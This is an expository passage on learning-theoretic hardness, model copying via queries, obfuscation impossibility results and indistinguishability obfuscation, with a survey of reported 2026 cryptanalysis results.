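In *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, Bshouty, Cleve, Gavaldà, Kannan and Tamon (1996) proved a much more general result, which covers any Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) of limited size. With equivalence queries and an NP oracle, their learner finds an equivalent circuit in expected polynomial time. In each round, it uses the oracle to draw a small, roughly random sample of the circuits that fit the counterexamples so far. Its hypothesis is the sample's majority vote. If more than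 three quarters of all the fitting circuits agree on an input, the sample's majority will almost certainly agree with them. So when a counterexample shows that the majority vote is wrong, at least about a quarter of the fitting circuits were also wrong on that input. Each round therefore eliminates a constant fraction of the candidates, and a polynomial number of rounds is enough.

If P equals NP, ordinary computers can efficiently simulate the oracle. Random tests can replace equivalence queries, as they did for automata, so every function with a small circuit would then be PAC learnable. Proving unconditionally that some class of these functions is unlearnable would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. This is why every hardness result about small circuits and networks in this section depends on an assumption.

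### From ciphers to neural networks

Kearns and Valiant connected cryptography to neural networks in 1989. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a bit but only the key's owner can decrypt it. An outsider can therefore make unlimited correctly labelled ciphertexts by encrypting random bits. A learner that could predict the labels of new ciphertexts from such examples would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant included some precomputed values in each input, which made the rest of decryption simple enough for Boolean formulas, finite automata and shallow threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a neural network whose neurons output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some limit, and 0 otherwise.

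This argument covers only random examples. A learner with queries can submit strings that no honest encryption would produce, and the answers may help it. Queries do help with automata, since L* efficiently learns any automaton from queries and random tests.

Angluin and Kharitonov addressed that gap in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991). They proved that Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn even with queries, using ciphers that stay secure when an attacker can request decryptions. They also found a way to make queries useless for DNF formulas. Typical inputs come with a digital signature, and the function gives the same fixed answer to any input without a valid one. The learner cannot forge signatures, so it already knows the answer to any new query it could construct. Therefore, if a slightly stronger kind of one-way function exists, queries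 cannot make DNF learnable on arbitrary distributions unless random examples already suffice. Vardi's evidence that random examples do not suffice then suggests that DNF is hard even with queries. Jackson's algorithm does not contradict this, because it needs uniformly random inputs, which almost never carry a valid signature.

Pseudorandom functions also make learning with queries hard on uniformly random inputs, provided that a shallow network can compute them. The tree construction is too deep for this because it applies G once for every input bit. In 1997, Naor and Reingold found a much shallower function. Its key is a list of secret numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_n, and its output is a public number g raised to the product of a₀ and the secret numbers for the input bits that are 1. For input 101, the output is g^(a₀a₁a₃), computed in a suitable group. A threshold circuit of constant depth and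 polynomial size can compute this function. The security proof assumes that, given g^a and g^b, nobody can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group. In 2012, Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen constructed shallow pseudorandom functions from lattice problems.

Modern networks use ReLU neurons and take real numbers as inputs. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka studied such networks in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), with inputs drawn from a bell curve. They start from a hard function on bits and build a network that treats positive inputs as one bit value and negative inputs as the other. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, so the network can only approximate this conversion near zero, using a steep ramp. The construction forces the output to zero whenever an input falls on the ramp. The network's outputs therefore reveal nothing that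 the original function's outputs would not.

Chen and colleagues prove that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples, under a lattice assumption. Their hardness result for learners with value queries needs more layers, though still a constant number, so that the network can compute a pseudorandom function.

| Result | Functions | Hard from random examples? | Hard with queries? |
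|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Finite automata | Yes | No, L* learns them |
| Kearns and Valiant | Shallow threshold circuits | Yes | Their proof does not cover it |
| Angluin and Kharitonov | Shallow threshold circuits | Yes | Yes |
| Naor and Reingold | Shallow threshold circuits, uniform inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Yes | Their proof does not cover it |
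| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks, a larger constant depth | Yes | Yes |

### What a hard class implies about one model

A commercial language model has dozens of layers, so some settings of its weights would compute a pseudorandom function. The theorems show only that every efficient learner fails on a member of the class with a randomly chosen key, so they don't rule out copying a particular model through its API. The same class also contains networks that compute parities or always output zero, which are easy to learn from queries. Even a pseudorandom family can have a few keys that produce easily learned functions. If all of Naor and Reingold's secret numbers were zero, for example, the output would never change.

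Developers set a model's weights by training on data, not by drawing a random key, and successful training is evidence that the model's abilities are learnable. If gradient descent on a large body of text produces a model that translates French, then there is an efficient procedure for learning to translate French from examples, and a copier with similar data and computing power could run it. Training on examples alone could not have taught the model a pseudorandom function with an unknown key, because that would contradict the proof above.

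This argument covers only the abilities a model learns in training, and a developer who knows a key can write a pseudorandom function into the weights by hand. A copier may also lack the developer's data, and one who wants the model's exact answers, including its mistakes, may have a harder task.

Suppose a developer alters a model so that it answers normally unless a prompt begins with a particular 30-character code, in which case it outputs F_k of the rest of the prompt. Under the usual assumptions, copying the altered model's behavior on all prompts is provably hard, because even a customer who knows the code cannot predict a single new output bit of F_k better than chance. But the added function doesn't make the model's ordinary answers any harder to copy, because ordinary prompts never contain the code. A student model can imitate those answers as well as it could imitate the original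 model's.

Measuring real models might show whether they resemble the hard cases. The structure that Golowich and colleagues measured in a small language model makes copying easier, but their measure averages over text the model is likely to produce, so it would miss a component that such text never activates.

A provider could protect a useful ability in this way only if the ability itself depended on the key. Some services already meet this condition. For example, a bank can attach F_k(message) to each payment message as a tag, and later recompute the tag to check that nobody has altered the message. Someone who has seen a million tagged messages still cannot produce a valid tag for a new one. The tags are useful because outsiders cannot predict them. Translation and programming help are different because the customer wants answers that follow from the question by rules many other people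 also know.

### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, because such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem. Proving that P differs from NP might not show that they exist, since it would establish only that some problems are hard in the worst case, and cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every random key.

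In October 2026, AI systems disproved a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of constraints, each involving three of them. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on October 26, and within hours Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose computer-checked proof came from an internal Claude model. A simpler refutation appeared a month later, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

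Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that these results do not show that P equals NP. An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still much faster than any polynomial. The results also have no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Translating a search for a cipher key into 3-SAT also adds variables for the steps of the cipher's computation, thousands of them for the standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT can therefore still be slower than trying every key.

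Mathematicians soon applied the new counting methods to discrete logarithms, the problem of recovering a from g^a. An efficient solution would break Naor and Reingold's function. Three papers from late October and November give faster-than-exponential algorithms for elliptic curves. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), worked through the most recent one for P-256, a widely used curve. One of its steps, an exhaustive search, would alone take far more work than the entire best older attack, so Kanno sees no reason to lower the usual estimate of 2^128 operations.

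The older hardness results for formulas and threshold circuits assume that breaking RSA or factoring is hard. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that AI helped factor two RSA challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, by brute force, without new mathematics. Both are much smaller than the 2,048-bit numbers in common use. A large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms, which is the main reason cryptographers have turned to lattices.

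#### Structured and unstructured lattices

Lattice cryptography relies largely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations, which Vardi's results assume is hard. In the unstructured version, the coefficients of every equation are independent and random, so 256 equations in n = 256 unknowns need 65,536 coefficients.

Structured versions save space by deriving many equations from one. If the first has coefficients (5, 2, 7, 1), the next has (−1, 5, 2, 7) and the one after that (−7, −1, 5, 2). Each row shifts the previous one to the right and moves the last number to the front with its sign changed. This way, 256 coefficients determine all 256 equations. Module lattices, which several American encryption standards use, combine a small number k of such components. The regularity makes encryption faster, but attackers may be able to exploit it.

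On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems in time n^O(log n) when k is fixed. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, and it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, with all constants set to 1, n^(log n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024.

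The attack's constants are very large. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. The speed-up appears only as the size n of each component grows, and these two standards keep n at 256 and increase k instead. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, makes the same point about the lattice standards generally, none of which uses a component larger than 1,024. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will become practical.

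Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured systems. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

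Some cryptographers had distrusted structured lattices before this. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that attacks had already weakened ideal lattices, an especially regular kind, too much for any expert to recommend building on them. It added that a well-known 2012 proof of security for structured LWE assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard.

Unstructured LWE has also become slightly easier to solve. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for some combinations of error size and modulus. The improvement grows extremely slowly, since ln ln n is about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million, but it rules out fully exponential hardness for those combinations. The stronger of Vardi's two lower bounds for juntas and decision trees assumes such hardness,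 so it can hold only where Hu's algorithm does not apply.

The theorems about learning count an attack as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time, so a quasi-polynomial attack does not formally break a pseudorandom function. In practice, an owner's protection depends on how much computation the best attack needs for a key of a particular length, and none of these results reduces that amount for the lattice standards in use.

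#### Attacks that nobody has published

Engineers often use AES where theorists would write "pseudorandom function". In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. It also described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in production.

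The absence of a published attack became weaker evidence of security in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays reports from Axios and Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told the US National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on breaking encryption, and had then paused that research. On December 6, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation said today's computers could break a cryptographic system that such services rely on, but that ordinary Ethereum wallets were safe.

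An owner can avoid relying on a single assumption by combining two candidate pseudorandom functions, such as one based on AES and one on unstructured lattices. The owner gives them independent keys and adds their output bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. A copier would have to break both functions, because the sum is pseudorandom if either one is, just as adding any independent bit to a coin flip gives another coin flip.

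## Why a working program can reveal more than query access

An owner who sells only a program's answers to queries has to keep a machine running for as long as customers want answers. Selling the program itself would be simpler, but buyers could reverse-engineer it. Obfuscation would solve this problem if a compiler could rewrite any program so that it still worked but gave its holder no more information than queries would.

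Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone going on holiday whose colleague needs to read their encrypted emails about one urgent project. A short program could contain the decryption key, decrypt each message, and display it only if it mentions the project. But anyone who can read the code can copy the key and decrypt everything else. With perfect obfuscation, the owner could hand over the program safely.

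Even short programs can be very hard to understand, which gave some reason to think that obfuscation might make a program reveal no more than query access does. Barak gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Working out whether it ever stops would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman suggested that a programmer might make an encryption program so confusing that its owner could publish it with the secret key inside. In practice, attackers broke many obfuscation schemes, including the one that protected DVDs.

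### The definition of a virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave the goal a precise form. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) that meets three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
- Whatever one bit an efficient attacker A can compute from O(P), an efficient simulator S can compute by querying P.

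The bit might be a guess at whether the decryption key in P begins with a 1. For every attacker A there has to be a simulator S such that, for every program P, the gap

|Pr[A outputs 1 when given O(P)] − Pr[S outputs 1 when given queries to P]|

is negligible. The simulator also receives the size of P, but nothing else about its code. If a simulator can always match the attacker, then holding the program gives the attacker no advantage over querying it. This is called virtual black-box obfuscation.

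The definition limits the attacker's output to one bit because no general obfuscator could meet a definition that allowed long outputs. An attacker could then output O(P), which is a working program. If P computes a pseudorandom function, no simulator can produce a working program from queries. The one-bit limit rules out this trivial attack. It also makes an impossibility proof stronger, because it shows that obfuscation cannot protect even one bit in general.

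Some functions are easy to obfuscate under this definition. To obfuscate a parity function, an owner can publish the secret set of positions, because anyone could find that set with 100 queries. More generally, Barak and colleagues point out that any class of functions that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate. The owner runs the learning algorithm, uses P to answer its queries, and publishes the program it produces. The algorithm has no access to P's code, so its output can reveal only what queries would reveal.

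A password function is hard to learn exactly from queries, but cryptographers can obfuscate it. A login program can store a scrambled version of the password, scramble whatever the user types in the same way, and compare the results. Canetti and Wee proved that suitable scrambling methods meet the definition of obfuscation, or a slightly weaker version of it, under various complexity assumptions. To show that general obfuscation is impossible, Barak and colleagues therefore needed a function that is hard to learn from queries but whose secret can be recovered from every program that computes it.

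### A pair of programs that no obfuscator can hide

The proof starts with two programs, C and D, which share two random secrets, a and b. Suppose each secret is 100 bits long.

C outputs b when its input is a, and 100 zeros for every other input. It is a password function with a longer answer.

D takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Since some programs never stop, D ends the run after a fixed number of steps, chosen to be enough for any obfuscated version of C to finish.

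Someone who holds obfuscated versions of both programs can give the text of O(C) to O(D) as input. The result is always 1. Obfuscation doesn't change this, because D only runs its input, and O(C) has to give the same outputs as C. If a program Z that always outputs zeros replaces C, the result is 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 2^−100. The holder can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly by running one program on the other.

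Someone with only query access to both programs cannot do this. Each query to C has a chance of about 2^−100 of hitting a. Each query to D submits a program, and the chance that this program outputs the random string b on input a is again 2^−100. After a trillion queries, the chance of having seen a nonzero answer is about one in 10^18. As long as every answer is zero, the answers would have been the same with Z in place of C. A simulator therefore cannot match the attacker, which means that no obfuscator can protect this pair.

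A program is a short text, so whoever has it can give it to another program as input. Someone who can only make queries would need such a text to give to D, and cannot write one without knowing a and b. The program that always outputs 0 matches C on every input except one, but D rejects it because D tests that input.

### From two programs to one circuit

The definition covers a single program, so Barak and colleagues merge C and D into one program, F, which takes an extra bit. F behaves like C when that bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. Anyone who has an obfuscated F can fix the bit to 0 and then to 1 to get two programs, and run the second on the first. This proves the theorem for programs that accept inputs of any length.

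The argument does not yet cover circuits, which take inputs of a fixed length. If the merged circuit accepts 10,000 input bits, it needs more than 10,000 gates just to read them, and a description of it is longer still. Fixing the extra bit does not make the circuit much smaller, so the description of the half that behaves like C is too long to use as an input to the half that behaves like D. Giving D a longer input does not solve this, because it makes the whole circuit larger too.

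The solution is to let the holder submit C one gate at a time, with all the intermediate values encrypted. The new D contains an encryption key and performs three tasks:

1. It gives out encryptions of the individual bits of a.
2. It takes two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, such as AND, decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns an encryption of the result.
3. It takes 100 encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to b, outputs a. Otherwise it outputs zeros.

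Suppose the first gate in the holder's version of C computes the AND of input bits 1 and 2. The holder asks D for encryptions of the first two bits of a, sends them back with the instruction AND, and receives the encrypted value of that gate. Repeating this for every gate gives the holder an encryption of C(a), which is b. The third task then returns a unencrypted, and the holder can run C on it to get b. With Z in place of C, the same procedure produces encrypted zeros, and the third task returns nothing useful. The size of the circuit for C no longer matters, because D receives only a small piece of it at a time.

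A person who can only query C does not know its gates, so they cannot carry out this procedure. They can still use D to apply gates to encrypted bits, so the proof has to show that this does not weaken the encryption. Barak and colleagues encrypt each bit by adding it to an output of a pseudorandom function. They then imagine replacing D's responses to gate requests, one after another, with encryptions of 0. Anyone who noticed one of these replacements could break the encryption. After the last replacement, the gate requests return only encryptions of 0, so they cannot help anyone find a.

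### Why the theorem needs no assumption

The encryption in this proof exists only if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Barak and colleagues avoid assuming that they exist by showing that an efficient general-purpose obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

Suppose a program outputs a bit v on a secret input a, and 0 everywhere else. Let f(a, v, r) be the obfuscated version of this program when the obfuscator uses the coin flips r. If the obfuscator is efficient, f is easy to compute. The obfuscated program determines v, because it outputs 1 somewhere if v is 1 and nowhere if v is 0. Anyone who could invert f would learn v. But queries give almost no information about v, since they almost never equal a. If the obfuscator works, the obfuscated program gives an efficient attacker almost no information about v either, so f must be infeasible to invert.

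If an efficient obfuscator for all circuits existed, one-way functions would exist, and the construction with C and D would then defeat the obfuscator. So no such obfuscator exists, whether or not one-way functions do. To rule out obfuscators with unlimited computing time, Barak and colleagues still have to assume that one-way functions exist.

### What an unobfuscatable function reveals

Revealing one bit is enough to break the definition, but the same method can expose the complete source code. Barak and colleagues add a third part to the circuit, which outputs the code of D and another random secret, g, on input a. Someone who holds any program for the combined function can find a as before, then read off b, the code of D, and g, and use them to write out the original program. Someone with only query access cannot tell g from a random string.

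Such functions are called unobfuscatable. The attack works on every program that computes the function, so no way of scrambling the code can prevent it. The attack's running time is roughly the square of the program's running time.

It would be a mistake to read this theorem as evidence that APIs leak. For these functions, query access is safe, and releasing a program is what gives away the secret. The three kinds of function compare as follows:

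| Function | What queries reveal | What the best-disguised program reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Everything, after 100 queries | Everything |
| Password function | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, under suitable assumptions |
| Unobfuscatable function | Almost nothing about the secret g | The complete original source code |

Barak and colleagues use unobfuscatable functions to build a digital signature scheme that is secure against anyone who sees only signatures. Each signature comes with two extra items: the output of one of these functions on the message, and the owner's signing key with g added to it bit by bit. A forger who has collected a million signatures still sees the key only as masked by g, which looks random. But if the owner gives a branch office a program for signing messages, anyone there can recover g from the program, however well it is obfuscated, and use it to unmask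 the signing key.

Secure encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions can be built with the same weakness. Every program that encrypts with such a scheme reveals the key, so Diffie and Hellman's suggestion cannot work for all secure encryption schemes, though it may still work for particular ones.

Restricting obfuscators to simple programs does not help much. If factoring is hard, even the shallow threshold circuits discussed in the previous section can compute unobfuscatable functions. Allowing occasional errors does not help either, if for each input the obfuscator must still have a high probability of producing a program that is correct on that input. Barak and colleagues left open a weaker requirement, under which the obfuscated program only has to be correct on most typical inputs. In 2013, Bitansky and Paneth constructed functions that cannot be obfuscated even under this requirement,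 given a standard cryptographic assumption.

### Natural functions and auxiliary input

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". An email filter, for example, would not also run encrypted gates and reveal a secret when given the right result, so ordinary useful programs might still be obfuscatable, as the password function is.

*On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) argues that this hope is mostly misplaced, because an attacker rarely has only one obfuscated program. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob a program that decrypts her messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts her messages about recruitment, and both contain the same key. While Bob studies one program, the other is auxiliary input, extra information that may help him. The paper therefore gives the same auxiliary input to the attacker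 and the simulator, and requires the simulator to do as well as the attacker. It calls the input dependent if it can be related to the secret in the obfuscated program, as in Alice's case. If Bob's second program came from Carol, who has her own unrelated key, the input would be independent.

Their argument relies on an obfuscated program being short. Suppose f is a pseudorandom function that returns one bit, and its obfuscated program O(f) is a million bits long. Now take a list of two million inputs. A person with query access can look up the answers for the whole list. But there are only about 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits or fewer, and 2^2,000,000 possible lists of answers. If the answers were truly random, the chance that any program this short could reproduce them would be about 2^−1,000,000. Since f looks random, nobody can efficiently find such a program from queries, whereas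 the holder of O(f) already has one.

Goldwasser and Kalai reduce this advantage to learning one secret bit. Their auxiliary input is a program that contains the bit and outputs it when given a short program that produces the right answers for the list. Someone who holds O(f) can submit it and get the bit, while someone with only query access has no such program to submit.

This works only if the auxiliary program hides its own secret bit, so that program needs obfuscation too. Goldwasser and Kalai could therefore prove only an either/or result for dependent auxiliary input. Either nobody can obfuscate programs that release a bit when given the solution to a public puzzle, or nobody can obfuscate any pseudorandom function. The second possibility also covers encryption programs and randomized signature programs, if they generate their random choices pseudorandomly.

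For independent auxiliary input, Goldwasser and Kalai proved that obfuscation is impossible for a narrower class, which they call filter functions. A filter function computes an ordinary keyed function, such as a signature, but gives the answer only to users who also supply a proof of some claim about the input. For example, a certification authority might sign a customer's identity only if the customer supplies a secret that proves ownership of it. The result covers filters that can check any claim with a short, easily verified proof. The auxiliary input is a second filter function with an unrelated key. It requires a proof that some short program gives the answers listed in the input, and the obfuscated program is itself that proof. The supposed obfuscator can hide the second filter's key, so the argument needs no other kind of obfuscation.

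In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) extended the independent case to all pseudorandom functions. They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a weaker guarantee, under which nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same length and behaviour. Their auxiliary program takes any sufficiently short program, runs it on the list, and applies a second pseudorandom function, with its own key, to the answers. Someone who holds O(f) can submit it and get the resulting value, while someone with only query access can learn the answers on the list but cannot compute the value from them.

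To prove this, Bitansky and colleagues imagine replacing f's answers with random ones. Almost certainly, no short program gives those random answers, so no input makes the auxiliary program apply its function to them. Changing the function's value at those answers therefore doesn't change the auxiliary program's behaviour. By assumption, nobody can then tell the changed version from the original, so nobody can work out the value.

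The result also applies if the definition drops auxiliary input and instead requires a universal simulator, which takes any attacker's code as input and matches that attacker's success. The original definition says only that a simulator exists for each attacker and gives no way of finding it, so an attacker might break an obfuscated program in practice without anyone learning how to do the same from queries. Bitansky and colleagues prove that requiring a universal simulator is equivalent to requiring security with auxiliary input. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no pseudorandom function meets that requirement.

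These theorems cover natural functions, but they prove something weaker about them than the original result. The signature scheme built by Barak and colleagues exposes its own signing key. In the attacks with auxiliary input, the secret comes from the auxiliary program, which releases it to anyone who supplies a working copy of the function. The attack shows that the holder has a short program that someone with only query access lacks, but not that the holder can extract the function's key. These results leave open whether someone could safely publish an obfuscated program for a particular natural pseudorandom function if buyers had no such auxiliary program. They do rule out the guarantee a seller would want, one that holds whatever else the buyer has.

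By contrast, Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for password functions remains secure with independent auxiliary input. For dependent auxiliary input, they note that Canetti's method works under a strong assumption about discrete logarithms, while Wee's probably does not.

### Obfuscation with quantum states

All these attacks rely on the holder's ability to read and copy the program's text. A quantum state has no such text, nobody can generally copy an unknown one, and measuring it usually disturbs it. An owner might therefore encode an ordinary program in a quantum state that buyers could run but not inspect.

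Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020), in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*, proved that no general method of this kind exists if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors (LWE). They had to overcome two difficulties to adapt the proof by Barak and colleagues.

First, running the state is a quantum computation, so the holder must apply quantum gates to encrypted quantum data. A classical circuit like D cannot do this. Alagic and colleagues instead use quantum fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key. The holder can then apply the gates alone, and the hidden function can remain an ordinary classical circuit.

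The second difficulty is that the attack needs to use the state several times, but running the state might destroy it. For an ordinary query, the correct output is a definite string, so the holder can copy it and run the computation backwards to restore the state. The encrypted computation, however, may produce a mixture of many ciphertexts that all decrypt to the same answer, and copying one of them could damage the state. Alagic and colleagues therefore put the encrypted computation last. Before running it, the holder queries the function to get a small obfuscated program that checks whether a ciphertext decrypts to b. This program only has to perform a computation and compare the result with a hidden target, and cryptographers can obfuscate such programs under a variant of the LWE assumption.

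The original theorem needs no assumption, but the quantum version assumes that LWE is hard, which nobody has proved. Alagic and colleagues say that their functions, too, are somewhat contrived. They leave open whether quantum states could hide some smaller class of functions that no ordinary program can hide.

Ananth and La Placa, working independently at the same time, used similar techniques to show that general quantum copy protection is impossible. Copy protection would let a buyer run a program but not make a second working copy. Their attacker recovers the whole program, though their proof needs one more assumption about the encryption.

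### Extracting a decision tree from a network's weights

These impossibility proofs use functions, or auxiliary programs, designed to give an advantage to whoever holds the program. Boix-Adserà looks for a similar advantage in trained neural networks. In PAC-distillation, the copier has the source model's weights and random inputs, and searches a chosen class of simpler models for one whose output rarely differs from the source's on such inputs.

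A copier who has the model needs far fewer inputs. Boix-Adserà proves that if the simpler class can match every source model as closely as desired, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough, however many models the two classes contain. With ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 460 inputs, up to a constant factor. In the earlier calculation, learning one of 2^100 functions took about 7,400 labelled examples, and that number grows with the size of the class. However, the theorem does not show how to find the simpler model efficiently.

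For decision trees, Boix-Adserà does provide an efficient algorithm, on the assumption that the network represents the steps of the tree in a simple way. Let φ(x) be the list of values that the network's neurons take on input x. For each path from the root of the tree to any node, there must be a list of coefficients w such that

w · φ(x) = 1 if x follows that path, and 0 if it does not.

This must hold for every input, and the coefficients must not be too large. Suppose the tree first tests bit 7 and, if it is on, tests bit 12. Then one weighted sum of the neurons' values must show whether bit 7 is on, and another must show whether both bits are on.

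A person who has the weights can check such a guess by running the network on many inputs, recording the neurons' values, and using linear regression to see whether a suitable weighted sum exists. They can therefore look for the tree one test at a time. With 100 input bits, there are at most 200 ways to extend a path by one test, because the test can require any one of the bits to be on or off. Someone without access to the neurons would see only the final output, which combines the effects of all the paths.

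If inputs are uniformly random, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of input bits, the number of leaves, the number of neurons, and the sizes of the coefficients and neuron values. For an arbitrary distribution, the time is also polynomial in 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. That is manageable for a tree of depth 10, where 2^r is about 1,000, but not for one of depth 40, where it is about a trillion.

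The assumption about φ is demanding because it requires exact equality on every input. Boix-Adserà cites many experiments in which simple weighted sums of neuron values reveal meaningful features of the input. The algorithm also recovered trees from deep networks that Boix-Adserà had trained to compute them. But the theorem applies only if the network computes a small decision tree, and Boix-Adserà notes that many networks learn functions that no small tree can express.

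The algorithm is faster than known query methods only at writing out an explicit tree, and nobody has proved that queries could not do as well. A copier who only wants accurate predictions on uniformly random inputs does not need the weights, because the Kushilevitz–Mansour method learns decision trees efficiently from queries.

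## Weaker forms of obfuscation and the idea of shipping a hidden model

Since no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, cryptographers looked for a weaker guarantee that might be possible for all programs. Barak and colleagues proposed one in the same 2001 paper. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, rewrites a program so that it computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. If C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, then for every efficient test T the gap

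|Pr[T outputs 1 when given iO(C₁)] − Pr[T outputs 1 when given iO(C₂)]|

must be negligible.

### What two equivalent programs can hide

Suppose one program computes (x + 1)² and another, padded to the same length, computes x² + 2x + 1. The definition guarantees only that someone who receives the obfuscated version of one of them cannot tell which it was. For short polynomials like these, an obfuscator that multiplies out the brackets and prints the result would satisfy the definition perfectly, because both programs would become the same text.

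Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can leave the password in a password program readable. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) studies programs called ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the input bits in a fixed order and branch after each test. Every function these diagrams can compute has a unique smallest diagram, which can be found efficiently. Printing that diagram is therefore a perfect iO for this class. But the smallest diagram for a password function compares the input with the password bit by bit, so anyone can read the password from it.

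An owner can still use iO to hide a secret by arranging for programs with different secrets to compute the same function. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that contains a secret bit and outputs it only if the user enters the solution to a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program containing 0 and the program containing 1 both reject every input, so they compute the same function. iO then hides the bit, whether or not an attacker knows the puzzle is unsolvable. If a solution exists, the two programs compute different functions, and iO no longer guarantees that the bit is hidden.

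### The best possible disguise

Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient iO achieves what they call best-possible obfuscation: its output reveals no more than any other program of the same size for the same function. Suppose someone has a method for extracting information from iO(C₁), and let C₂ be any such program. Anyone with C₂ can obfuscate it and apply the same method to iO(C₂). The results must look the same, since otherwise the method would distinguish iO(C₁) from iO(C₂). So anything the method extracts from iO(C₁) can also be extracted from C₂.

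With indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), an owner doesn't have to find the best way to hide a program. A login program that stores a scrambled password hides it well, as long as the scrambling is secure. If the scrambling is also one-to-one, a program that stores the password in plain text computes the same function. The owner can pad the plain-text version to the length of the scrambled one and apply iO for general circuits. The result reveals no more than the scrambled version would, even though the owner never had to write it.

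Best-possible obfuscation does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. Every program for an unobfuscatable function exposes its source code, so the best-obfuscated one does too. Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that if P equals NP, a perfect and efficient iO exists for all circuits. It finds the smallest equivalent circuit, choosing the first in alphabetical order if there are several, and outputs it. But one-way functions would then not exist, and almost no cryptographic secret would be safe. To hide a key, cryptographers have to combine iO with other assumptions.

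### Building an obfuscator

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate iO for all circuits. They start with shallow circuits and convert each one into a sequence of steps. Each step has two matrices, one for an input bit of 0 and one for an input bit of 1. To run the program, the holder picks the matrix that matches the input at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices together. The product is the identity matrix exactly when the output is 0. The obfuscator mixes in random matrices that cancel in the full product. It also encodes the matrix entries so that the holder can multiply the matrices and check whether the product is the identity, but cannot read the entries.

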